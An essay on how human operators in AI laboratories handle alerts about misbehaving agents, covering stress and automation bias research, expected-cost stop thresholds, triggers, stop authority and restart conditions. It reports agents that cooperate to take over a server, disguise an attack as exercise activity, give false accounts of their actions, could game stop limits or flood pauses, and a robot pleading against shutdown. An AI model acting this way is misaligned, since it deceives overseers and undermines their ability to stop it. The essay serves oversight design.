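In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled and never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. French investigators cited surprise as a major factor. One accident isn't enough to separate the effects of surprise from those of poor training or confusing instruments, but it shows how little time a crew may have to correct a mistaken understanding of what is happening.

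Emergencies tend to combine surprise with other difficulties. In *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a research review for NASA, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) point out that pilots in an emergency have to carry out procedures they seldom practise and choose a course of action, often with a heavy workload and ambiguous indications. An engineer isolating a server during a live evaluation for the first time would face similar difficulties.

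In cybersecurity evaluations, the opposite danger is that a serious alert may not surprise anyone. People who expect agents to attack machines have an explanation ready for almost anything the agents do.

### Fatigue at night and at weekends

Fatigue may matter more than acute stress for someone on call. *A meta-analysis of the impact of short-term sleep deprivation on cognitive variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) found that losing sleep had a large effect on lapses of simple attention (−0.78) but little or none on the accuracy of reasoning (−0.13). A tired engineer may therefore reason well enough about an alert but be slow to notice it, or miss an important line.

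People who reason accurately on a short test may still struggle to keep up with a changing situation. Harrison and Horne (1999), in *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making*, had ten people play a business game in which conditions kept changing. After a night without sleep, the players stuck to approaches that had stopped working. The sample was small, and the players had been awake for more than 30 hours, far longer than most on-call engineers.

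An engineer woken by a page is groggy for a while, and the grogginess can last for much of a 30-minute window. On weekends, a tired engineer may also have fewer colleagues around to notice a mistake, though weekend duty isn't tiring in itself.

### Carrying on with the plan

People often continue with a plan after the evidence has turned against it. Aviation researchers call this plan continuation, and the standard example is a pilot who keeps flying towards the destination as the weather gets worse. The plan was sensible at the start, but the bad news arrives in small pieces, none of which seems enough to justify turning back.

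Having chosen the plan makes this worse. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), Staw asked 240 business students to divide research money between two parts of a company. Students who had made an earlier investment themselves and then learned that it had failed gave the failing part about $13 million of a possible $20 million. Those who learned that somebody else's investment had failed gave it about $9 million. The money was imaginary and the students had no deadline, so the experiment shows the tendency but not how strong it would be in an incident.

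An evaluation run encourages the same behaviour. Its owner has planned it, paid for the computing time and perhaps promised results by Monday. Each odd event has an innocent explanation, and the run is closer to finishing at each alert. Stress could add to this by making people less flexible, but a rested, calm owner would be susceptible too. Other habits, such as trusting a machine because it is usually right, can also keep an operator from stepping in.

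### Recognising the pattern

Some people decide well under pressure despite all this. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders, explained how. Experienced commanders recognise a fire as a familiar type, so they know what to look for, what should happen next and what action normally works. They imagine carrying out that action, and if they foresee a problem, they adjust it or try another. They take the first one that seems workable, usually without comparing options. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein (1993) helped to bring together research on how people make such decisions in their own jobs rather than in laboratory puzzles.

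This account changes how the experiment with 101 students might be interpreted. Considering only one option is a fault in a novice, but an expert who does so may be showing skill, having already ruled out the others without needing to think about them. Recognition also uses less working memory, so stress should impair it less.

However, recognition is only as reliable as the experience behind it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, agreed that it requires a situation with regular cues to what will happen and a chance to learn those cues from feedback. Firefighters soon find out whether they were right, but operators who dismiss an alert or stop a run often don't. The cues also change, because new models behave differently from old ones.

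Recognizing a familiar pattern can also both help and mislead operators in the same incident. On 5 July OpenAI's responders dealt with the takeover of Artifactory much as good security staff would deal with any break-in. But separate agents were helping one another, and the familiar label "compromised server" didn't cover that. Ordinary security expertise will help operators with the familiar parts of an AI incident, but it may make the unfamiliar part harder to see.

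### From the laboratory to an alert

Few laboratory stressors resemble a real incident. Ice water and a hostile audience are unpleasant for a few minutes, whereas an incident can last for hours and have consequences for other people and for the operator's job. Studies of more severe stress don't come much closer. Courses that prepare American troops for capture do impair working memory and problem-solving, but they also deprive people of food and sleep, so nobody can tell how much of the harm comes from stress alone.

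The source of the stress also differs. Most participants in these experiments worry about a speech and then do an unrelated puzzle. According to the leading theory that Shields and colleagues describe, stress diverts mental resources towards whatever is causing it. An operator's stress comes from the alert, which is also the task. The experiments could therefore exaggerate how badly operators would handle the alert itself, while giving a fair idea of how much else they would miss. The effect sizes are a guide to which abilities are vulnerable, but they can't reliably predict how many alerts a team will get wrong.

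In the table below, the middle column is inference. No study has tested these pairings on people handling AI alerts.

| Effect | How it might show in an operator (inference) | Evidence for the effect in people |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention | Traces the alert to its source and overlooks an odder clue in the same log | Long-standing idea, now qualified |
| Fewer options considered | Chooses between "stop everything" and "leave it" without thinking of a pause | One student experiment; hurried search did better in another |
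| Weaker working memory | Loses track of which runs and passwords the team has already checked | Meta-analysis; small effect, larger under heavy load |
| Less flexible thinking | Goes on treating a type of alert as harmless after it has become dangerous | Six experiments, plus one on learning new dangers |
| Changed appetite for risk | Stops too readily or too reluctantly | Conflicting |
| Better control of habitual actions | Resists closing an alert by reflex | Few experiments, with disputed sorting of tasks |
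| Surprise | Keeps looking for a fault in the monitoring tool instead of a new explanation | Mainly accident investigations |
| Fatigue | Answers the page late, or misses one line in a long log | Meta-analysis; large effect on attention |
| Plan continuation | Gives the run "ten more minutes" several times over | Aviation experience and experiments on failing investments |
| Misplaced recognition | Handles cooperating agents as an ordinary break-in | Follows from research on expertise; little direct testing |

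## Why people fail to overrule machines

Operators can follow a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Complacency is the related habit of no longer checking a machine because it seems to work. Both can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, such as when an engineer closes a serious alert because a screening tool labelled it harmless. They can also lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because no machine pointed it out, such as when an engineer never looks at a run because no alert arrived.

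Workload makes complacency more likely. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the machine for their attention. Checking the machine less is partly sensible, since a busy person should spend the least time on whatever seems least likely to fail.

People are less likely to overrule a machine that has been reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more reliable monitoring tool may still be safer overall because it makes fewer errors, but people will probably catch a smaller share of them.

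The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* likewise reports that AI may more easily mislead people who view it positively. This is a concern for AI laboratories, whose staff presumably think better of AI than most people do.

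### Experiments with robots

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. It took some of them to the wrong room first, and in a few cases it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through.

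Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that everyone followed the robot, even if it had performed badly before. People questioned it only in a variant of the experiment where it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers had some reason to take a different exit, because smoke filled the hallway they had come through. But in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. A calm exercise could therefore make operators look more sceptical than they would be during an incident.

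In other experiments, people abandoned judgements they had already made. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission run with 135 people and repeated online with 423. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile.

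| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The participants' mistake was to credit the robot with skill it had never shown. It had told them that it could make mistakes, and nothing they saw showed that it was good at the task, yet in the second experiment they rated the robots' ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Giving weight to a second opinion is reasonable for someone who is unsure, and if the robot had been as accurate as the participants, either answer would have been an equally good choice when they disagreed. People also deferred to the robot more readily when they were less confident, and operators are seldom confident about an ambiguous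 alert.

A machine can also make people reluctant to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people the chance to turn off a robot they had just interacted with. The robot begged about half of them not to. Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot* reports that 13 of the 43 people who heard this plea left it on. People hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a plain machine beforehand and then objected. They lost nothing by leaving it on, so some may have done so out of politeness. An AI agent could discourage a shutdown without pleading, for example by pointing out that a pause would waste thirty hours of work.

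### Persuasive language models

Language models can argue, which the warning systems in older experiments could not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the answer it argued for was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer.

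An adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95 per cent of students, while one that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61 per cent. Roughly 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The adviser was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one.

The 61 per cent probably overstates the danger, because students had felt especially unsure about the fifth question. On the fourth question, where they had started out confident, the always-wrong adviser persuaded only 35 per cent of those it disagreed with. Feedback also made a large difference. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without revealing the answers, students did not learn which advisers to trust. The always-wrong adviser persuaded 48 per cent and the always-right one 38 per cent.

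GPT-4.5 is an old model that OpenAI has withdrawn, and newer models may well argue better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people held live text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader. The AI was more persuasive than even the experts. However, nobody in these experiments could consult server logs, as an operator usually can.

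### When the suspected system explains itself

Suppose the engineer asks an agent why it is probing another server, and it replies that the server belongs to the test. The reply could be true, mistaken or deceptive. Students in the GPT-4.5 experiment noticed when their adviser was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, even though the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

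Engineers should be allowed to question the agent, since it may have more information about its run than anyone on duty. But the engineer still has to confirm the answer independently, which may take only a minute or two with a list of the evaluation's approved targets. An answer such as "I judged this to be within the spirit of the task" gives the engineer nothing to check and should count for very little.

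*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase people's reliance on bad AI advice, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance. An engineer could therefore write down a provisional judgement, and the evidence for it, before reading the agent's account.

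A short written statement is probably safer than a conversation. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues found that discussion with an AI adviser persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer. Pausing the agent before checking its claims also removes the pressure to accept them quickly.

### When another AI tool calls the alert harmless

Many alerts will reach the engineer through a separate AI tool that sorts them by urgency and may attach a verdict such as "expected test activity". All the conditions for complacency are then present, because the engineer is busy, the tool is usually right, and disagreeing with it requires reading the log.

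The engineer also gets little feedback, because nobody normally reopens a dismissed alert to see whether the tool was right. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people in this position will not learn how much to trust the tool. A laboratory could investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts from scratch and send the results to the people on call.

An AI agent and the tool that checks its activity may both reassure an engineer on the basis of the same evidence. If the tool judged the activity harmless because the agent wrote that its target was simulated, the verdict does not independently confirm the agent's claim. The tool can also rely on other software. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that audit code rely too much on assurances from an older type of code scanner. Operators therefore need to see the evidence behind a verdict. A second engineer may not help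 if both engineers start by reading the verdict, because automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

### How often experts make these mistakes

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks, and professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Three of the nine tested experts on familiar work and found a much weaker effect. The four that found no bias also tested experts on familiar work. But experts can still show automation bias, and few operators have much expertise in AI incidents yet.

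In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue with AI advice. The advice led them to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times, in about 7 per cent of assessments, and to correct a wrong judgement 29 times. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the experts must have abandoned correct judgements more than 7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

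### Rejecting good advice

Telling operators to distrust machines would be a poor remedy, because people also reject correct machine advice. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds, then offered them advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public, but both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

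The cadets were less likely than the public to follow bad advice, but no more likely to take good advice. Their training may not explain the difference, since they were already better at the task in practice and the researchers surveyed them three years after the public. Some people who "rejected" correct advice may also have been sure of their own answer without particularly distrusting AI. More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Operators could learn which of their tools have been tested, and on what.

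Rejecting a machine's assessment can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it based on their own mistaken judgement.

False alarms are a common cause of this kind of distrust. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, point out that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that one event in a thousand is dangerous, and that a tool flags 99 per cent of dangerous events and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Only about one flag in 21 will be real, and engineers will soon find the tool tiresome. Yet only about one unflagged event in 98,000 will be dangerous, so someone who ignores the tool because of its false alarms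 discards strong evidence. The calculation holds only while events resemble those used to test the tool, and a new model may behave differently.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But two small experiments in Berlin suggest that people check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail, though mainly for the same kind of failure.

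Both studies used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Trainees could check its work by looking up tank levels and gas flows themselves. Everyone was warned that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail during training.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to false diagnoses from an automated aid and only warned others that the aid could be wrong. The trainees who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they didn't monitor the system more when the aid reported nothing, so they were no better prepared for a fault it missed.

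In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid. For half of them, the aid failed to report two of ten faults during training. The other half were only warned that it could fail. In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Eighty per cent of the students who had only been warned overlooked that fault, against 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed a second fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, because the warned group had learned from the first.

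When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of participants carried out the wrong repair, and having seen missed alarms made no difference.

| Failure seen in training | Watching for unreported faults | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses | No clear change | More thorough |
| Missed alarms | More frequent | No change |

About a fifth of those who made the wrong repair had looked up everything they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. A checklist that makes operators open the right logs would not have prevented their mistake. They also needed practice in working out what the evidence would look like if the machine were mistaken.

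The guide-robot experiment seems to contradict this, because those volunteers had seen the robot fail and followed it anyway. They may have regarded finding a conference room and finding a fire exit as different abilities, which would fit the Berlin results. The alarm and smoke may also have kept them from applying what they had learned. The Berlin students were trained and tested on the same day, in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered the lesson a month later or applied it in a real emergency.

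Exercises for AI operators should include each way the machines can mislead them: a monitor that fails to raise an alarm, a sorting tool that wrongly dismisses an alert, and an agent that gives a plausible but false account of its actions. In other exercises, the tool should give correct advice that looks doubtful at first, and scoring should penalize needless stops as well as missed ones. Otherwise trainees can do well by always disagreeing with the machine.

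Exercises also have to contain far more machine errors than real work does, or trainees would rarely meet one. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that failures affect people's behaviour more strongly than reliable service does. Trainers should therefore tell operators the tool's actual error rate. Otherwise, someone who has just watched it fail in three out of six exercises may go back on call expecting it to be wrong half the time.

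## Settling authority, triggers and defaults before an incident

An operator who knows how often a monitoring tool is wrong still needs to know how sure to be before stopping a run. Suppose one alert in 20 is real. Two trainers might disagree about whether those odds justify stopping a valuable evaluation, and even if both designed good exercises, their trainees would learn opposite habits. Before it trains anybody, an organisation therefore has to decide who may stop what, on what evidence, and what happens if nobody decides in time.

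### How sure an operator needs to be

Let F be the cost of a needless stop, and let M be the extra loss from a missed stop, compared with stopping at once. Let p be the probability that the incident is real. Stopping wastes F if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Carrying on loses M if the incident is real, so its expected cost is pM. Stopping is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

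p > F / (F + M)

If a needless stop costs $200,000 and a missed one costs $10 million (both figures are invented), stopping has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a real problem exceeds 200,000 / 10,200,000, or about 2 per cent. An operator who is 97 per cent sure that nothing is wrong should still stop the run, because the remaining 3 per cent is above that threshold.

Nobody will know F and M precisely, but the threshold depends only on their ratio, and a rough estimate of that is often enough. If M were $5 million, the threshold would be about 4 per cent, and if it were $20 million, about 1 per cent. Deciding whose losses to count makes a bigger difference. If the laboratory bore only $1 million of the $10 million loss and ignored the rest, its threshold would rise to 17 per cent. The organisation's leaders should decide in writing whether to count harm to outsiders in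 full.

### Investigating against the clock

Operators can also investigate for a fixed time and then stop the system unless they have cleared the alert. Suppose the investigation takes 30 minutes and a real incident does $30,000 of harm a minute, so the harm during the investigation (D) is $900,000. Suppose also that the investigation clears 80 per cent of false alarms (c) and never clears a real incident.

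| Choice | Loss if the alarm is false | Loss if the incident is real |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | M = $10,000,000 |
| Stop at once | F = $200,000 | 0 |
| Investigate, then stop unless cleared | (1 − c)F = $40,000 | D = $900,000 |

The right-hand column shows the losses that stopping at once would have avoided. The $40,000 is there because the inquiry fails to rule out one false alarm in five, which leads to a needless stop.

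Carrying on and investigating cost the same when pM = pD + (1 − p)(1 − c)F. Solving for p gives the lower limit:

p = (1 − c)F / [(1 − c)F + M − D] = 40,000 / 9,140,000, or about 0.4 per cent

Investigating and stopping at once cost the same when pD + (1 − p)(1 − c)F = (1 − p)F. That gives the upper limit:

p = cF / (cF + D) = 160,000 / 1,060,000, or about 15 per cent

On these figures, operators should carry on if fewer than about one in 230 alerts of this kind is real, stop at once if more than about one in seven is real, and investigate if the rate is between the two. The imaginary screening tool described earlier, for which one flag in 21 was real, falls well inside this middle band. The band is wide, so operators don't have to estimate the probability to the nearest per cent.

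The limits move a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Carry on below | Stop at once above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 15% |
| The inquiry takes 10 minutes | 0.4% | 35% |
| The inquiry clears only 40% of false alarms | 1.3% | 8% |
| A needless stop costs $20,000 | 0.04% | 1.7% |
| A needless stop costs $2 million | 4% | 64% |
| A missed stop costs $100 million | 0.04% | 15% |
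| The inquiry wrongly clears one real incident in five | 0.5% | 6% |
| Harm runs at $300,000 a minute | 2% | 2% |

Raising M does not change the upper limit, because stopping and investigating both avoid the full loss. The last row has no middle band. Investigating is worth considering only if D is less than cM, here $8 million of harm in half an hour. If harm builds faster than that, the operator only has to decide whether to stop.

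Mythos 5 wrote reasoning that made an attack look like part of an exercise, so a hurried inquiry will wrongly clear some real incidents. The example assumes that harm builds steadily. An agent might do little damage for 25 minutes and then find an administrator's password, in which case the average harm per minute would make waiting look safer than it is.

The best choice changes again if freezing a run for half an hour costs $5,000 and reliably halts any harm. Pausing and then investigating is then better than investigating while the agent runs once p exceeds about 0.55 per cent (5,000 / 905,000). It is also better than ending the run at once, because the run resumes after most false alarms. So a laboratory that can pause its agents cheaply has little reason to leave a suspect one running while somebody reads the logs. Some runs don't pause cleanly, though, because they hold open connections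 that expire or because they tie up thousands of machines. An engineer should know which runs these are before an alert arrives.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August 2026 rule, which requires a pause unless staff can clear the alert within 30 minutes, resembles the investigate-then-stop option. Staff now have to justify continuing, whereas on 27 June the run could continue while a risk remained unexplained.

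OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity, so a real incident could run for an hour even if everyone met their targets. At the hypothetical rate of harm, that hour would cost $1.8 million, half of it before anyone had begun to investigate.

A bigger weakness is that OpenAI has not published a definition of a false alert. Under a loose reading of the new rule, the responders of 27 June could have called their alert false because it came from a known evaluation. A stricter test would clear an alert only if responders could show that the run had permission for the action, the target and the credentials it used. With that test, the rule would have caught the June case, provided the responders could see what the agents were doing on Artifactory.

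OpenAI hasn't specified how long its planned automatic termination would wait for paged staff to respond. By the same arithmetic, the wait should be very short, just long enough for a person to wake up and acknowledge the page. Waiting is worthwhile only because an inquiry clears false alarms. If nobody is investigating, c is zero and so is the upper limit. Where the run allows it, pausing would be a better default than termination, because it would preserve the evidence and a mistake would do less damage.

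### Stop rules for aircraft, reactors and rockets

Before each take-off, an airline crew works out a decision speed, called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The pilots can still brake to a halt on the runway up to that speed. Beyond it, they normally take off even with a failed engine and deal with the problem in the air. Many airlines add an earlier speed, often 80 or 100 knots. The captain will stop for almost any fault below that earlier speed, but only for something serious, such as a fire, between it and V1. The threshold for stopping rises as stopping becomes more dangerous.

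*Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (National Academies, 2024) outlines US flight rules that include another fixed point, the decision height for landing in poor visibility. A crew that reaches it without seeing the runway or its lights generally has to climb away. This is close to OpenAI's default, since the crew abandons the attempt unless it has the evidence it needs by a set point.

Reactor operators have limited discretion. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, their duties include shutting down the reactor if the automatic shutdown fails, or in other cases that the operating procedures specify. They report anomalies and uncertainties to a shift supervisor, who takes on the plant manager's responsibilities outside normal hours and should have the authority to resolve any problem that might affect safety. This means somebody at the plant can always make a decision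 at night, with technical advice from a safety engineer who isn't running the plant.

A stray rocket is probably the closest match to an AI incident. Rockets move quickly, the evidence is often incomplete, and the people at risk had no part in the launch. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on deliberately ending a flight, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), covers several problems that AI laboratories also have.

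Rocket safety teams plan for the loss of tracking data. If tracking fails, the rocket may still be flying well, in which case destroying it would create danger for no reason, or the same failure may have sent it off course. Because the team can't tell which, it starts a countdown and ends the flight if the data haven't returned by zero. The team calculates the countdown before launch for each stage of the flight, making it long enough for ordinary dropouts but short enough that the rocket can't reach a safety limit first. If the rocket was already outside the limits of a useful mission, the team normally ends the flight at once. An AI laboratory could treat lost logs in the same way, allowing a few minutes for a sealed test and no time for an agent that has just obtained a new password.

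The FAA also wants operators to end a flight before the rocket reaches conditions that could disable the abort system. Operators may similarly be unable to stop an AI agent that gains control of the monitoring tool or the servers that carry the stop command. Any threat to their ability to stop the agent should be a reason to stop it immediately, even if it has done little or no harm so far.

A rocket has to pass a check on its course and condition before it enters a phase of flight that exposes many more people to danger. A laboratory could require a similar check before an agent gains internet access or permission to change a live system. Operators would then make some of their decisions when they choose, while the agent waits.

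The FAA adds that an abort should never put the public at greater risk than continued flight. An Ariane 5 lifted off in the wrong direction in January 2018, apparently because of an error in its software inputs. The FAA holds that such a rocket may otherwise be healthy and should continue if the risk along its new path is acceptable. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a customer's database could do more damage than letting it finish, so operators need a safe stopping procedure for such jobs.

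These comparisons are imperfect because engineers can calculate where a rocket's debris will fall and how much distance an aircraft needs to stop, but nobody has comparable figures for agents. The agent may also be working to avoid the limit.

### Writing triggers that people can apply

Rocket crews may also abort when a vehicle looks "erratic", even if no specific rule covers the behaviour, but the FAA warns that this involves a lot of judgement and considers numerical rules far more reliable. For AI agents, a trigger such as "the agent contacted an address that is not on the approved list" leaves far less to argue about than "the agent is behaving suspiciously".

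OpenAI's draft triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. These are better than a general duty to report misalignment, but each still needs a sign that operators can observe. The sign might be a connection attempt that the firewall refused, for a boundary, or one run reading a file that another run wrote, for coordination. OpenAI also plans to sort misbehaviour during training by whether it calls for immediate containment, a fix during the run or a fix before the next one. This should help because, with a single alarm level, operators would have to treat a copied answer and a stolen password alike.

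Each trigger should lead to one of the three responses in the calculation. A laboratory can count how many past alerts of a given kind were real. If three in 40 were, the instructions on the operator's desk card should be to investigate or, if pausing would cause little disruption, to pause. For a new kind of alert, the people who set the rule will have no past cases to count and will have to guess. They should choose the more cautious response when one more mishap would expose people outside the laboratory to harm.

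Written triggers can also become outdated. The FAA recommends keeping only as many abort rules as adequate protection requires, since unnecessary ones complicate the system. AI triggers also need revisiting because models become more capable. AISI, for example, had made its judgement about open internet access for weaker models. The triggers should be reviewed for each new model before its first evaluation.

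### Who may stop a run, and who answers for it

The easier an action is to undo, the easier it should be to get permission for it. The division of authority below is one way to arrange this, and a small company would need fewer people.

| Action | Who may order it alone | If nobody with authority responds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | Any operator on duty | Software pauses it |
| End a run and isolate its test machines | The on-call security responder | The operator who paused it may do so |
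| Stop every run of a model, or isolate shared servers | The incident commander or a named deputy | The security responder may do so |
| Withdraw a model from customers | A named executive or deputy | The incident commander may do so |
| Restart after a real incident | Two people, neither of them the run's owner | The run stays stopped |

The run's owner can supply facts but shouldn't have a veto over a shutdown. Owners know the most about what an agent is supposed to be doing, but they are also the most likely to want to delay stopping it. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft of revised requirements, calls for safety roles that avoid conflict with other business roles, and for policies that put safety above production and project schedules.

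Operators also need to know that a reasonable stop won't harm their careers. If an operator correctly stops runs that each have a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, about four in five of those stops will turn out to be needless. A manager who shows disapproval each time is in effect raising the threshold for stopping, even if the written rule stays the same.

The IAEA encourages a "no blame" culture at nuclear plants. European aviation law uses a narrower idea, "just culture", under which organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions or mistakes in keeping with their experience and training, but don't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. Just culture seems the better model, since it also protects someone who follows the rule and lets a dangerous run continue. A laboratory could support it by charging lost computing time to a central budget instead of to the team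 whose run stopped. None of this gives an operator legal immunity, which would depend on the country and the case.

Operators who have the authority to act also need people they can consult. The IAEA wants shift supervisors to get prompt specialist help outside working hours, and suggests scheduling safety-sensitive work for times when staff are alert and support is available. AI laboratories could start their riskiest evaluations on a weekday morning, so that staff are at work when a new model is most likely to behave unexpectedly.

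### Whether stopping should be automatic

Some people will object, with good reason, that human operators are too slow for this preparation to matter. The FAA notes that when an abort system includes a human, the human delay is usually the longest and is highly uncertain, while hardware delays are typically under a second. Safety officers also take longer to respond when the rocket looked normal just before it failed. The problem is worse with AI agents that can try hundreds of commands in the time an engineer takes to reach a laptop.

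Cheap stops are worth automating. If a person would otherwise take 30 minutes, an automatic $5,000 pause avoids $900,000 of harm in a real incident, so it pays for itself if more than about one in 180 activations is real. But for a shutdown that costs $2 million when it is needless, the upper limit in the table was 64 per cent, and few alarms are that accurate. Software should therefore pause a run without human approval when the run crosses a measurable threshold, while anything broad or difficult to reverse should usually require a person's approval. Gruetzemacher makes a similar division for different reasons, arguing that laboratories can install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas the most drastic measures need authorisation at the level of national security.

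Even with automatic stops, people must still choose the limit that triggers a stop, notice when one should have happened and didn't, and decide whether one paused run means that 300 others should stop too. An agent might also learn to stay just inside a fixed limit, or set off so many pauses that staff turn the mechanism off. Nuclear plants back up automatic shutdown with trained operators, and AI laboratories will probably need both.

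The remaining delay can be measured. The FAA wants launch operators to estimate it by timing safety officers' responses to simulated failures, with noisy data and different kinds of malfunction, starting when the display shows the violation. A laboratory that timed its own staff this way could replace the invented 30 minutes in the calculation with a measured figure.

### When to restart

The same inequality applies to a restart, but nobody has to hurry. If keeping the system off for another day costs $50,000 and a repeat of the incident would cost $10 million, restarting today makes sense only if another day's work would reduce the chance of a repeat by less than about 0.5 percentage points. Operators who have fixed the server can seldom be that confident if nobody knows why the agents attacked it.

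After July, OpenAI stopped treating the return to service as automatic. It decides on each workload separately, with conditions covering the environment, network, prompts, monitoring and review, and it did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations. The IAEA asks plant staff to test equipment after work on it and confirm that it is back within approved limits before relying on it again. Put together with the demand for a known cause that Gruetzemacher and Raftari make, this suggests five conditions for restarting after a real incident:

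- Investigators can explain what the agent did and why the existing controls allowed it.
- Staff have removed the cause, along with any accounts, files or passwords the agent left behind or could still use.
- The repaired system has withstood a supervised attempt to repeat the incident.
- A monitor that would have caught the original behaviour is running, and somebody has tested it.
- Two people outside the run's own team have signed the decision, and the first new run is small.

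A cleared false alarm needs much less, perhaps one written sentence explaining why the alert was harmless and the name of whoever cleared it. If resuming a paused run took days of paperwork, operators would soon stop pausing runs.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of the human overseer's job. According to the European Commission's current *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some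 exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The same amendments weakened a general duty on AI literacy that has applied since February 2025. Companies previously had to do what they could to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to help staff learn about it without having to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

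Article 26 of the original Act adds that organisations using high-risk systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement starts on the same postponed dates. A trained overseer who has to ask permission to stop the system doesn't have the necessary authority.

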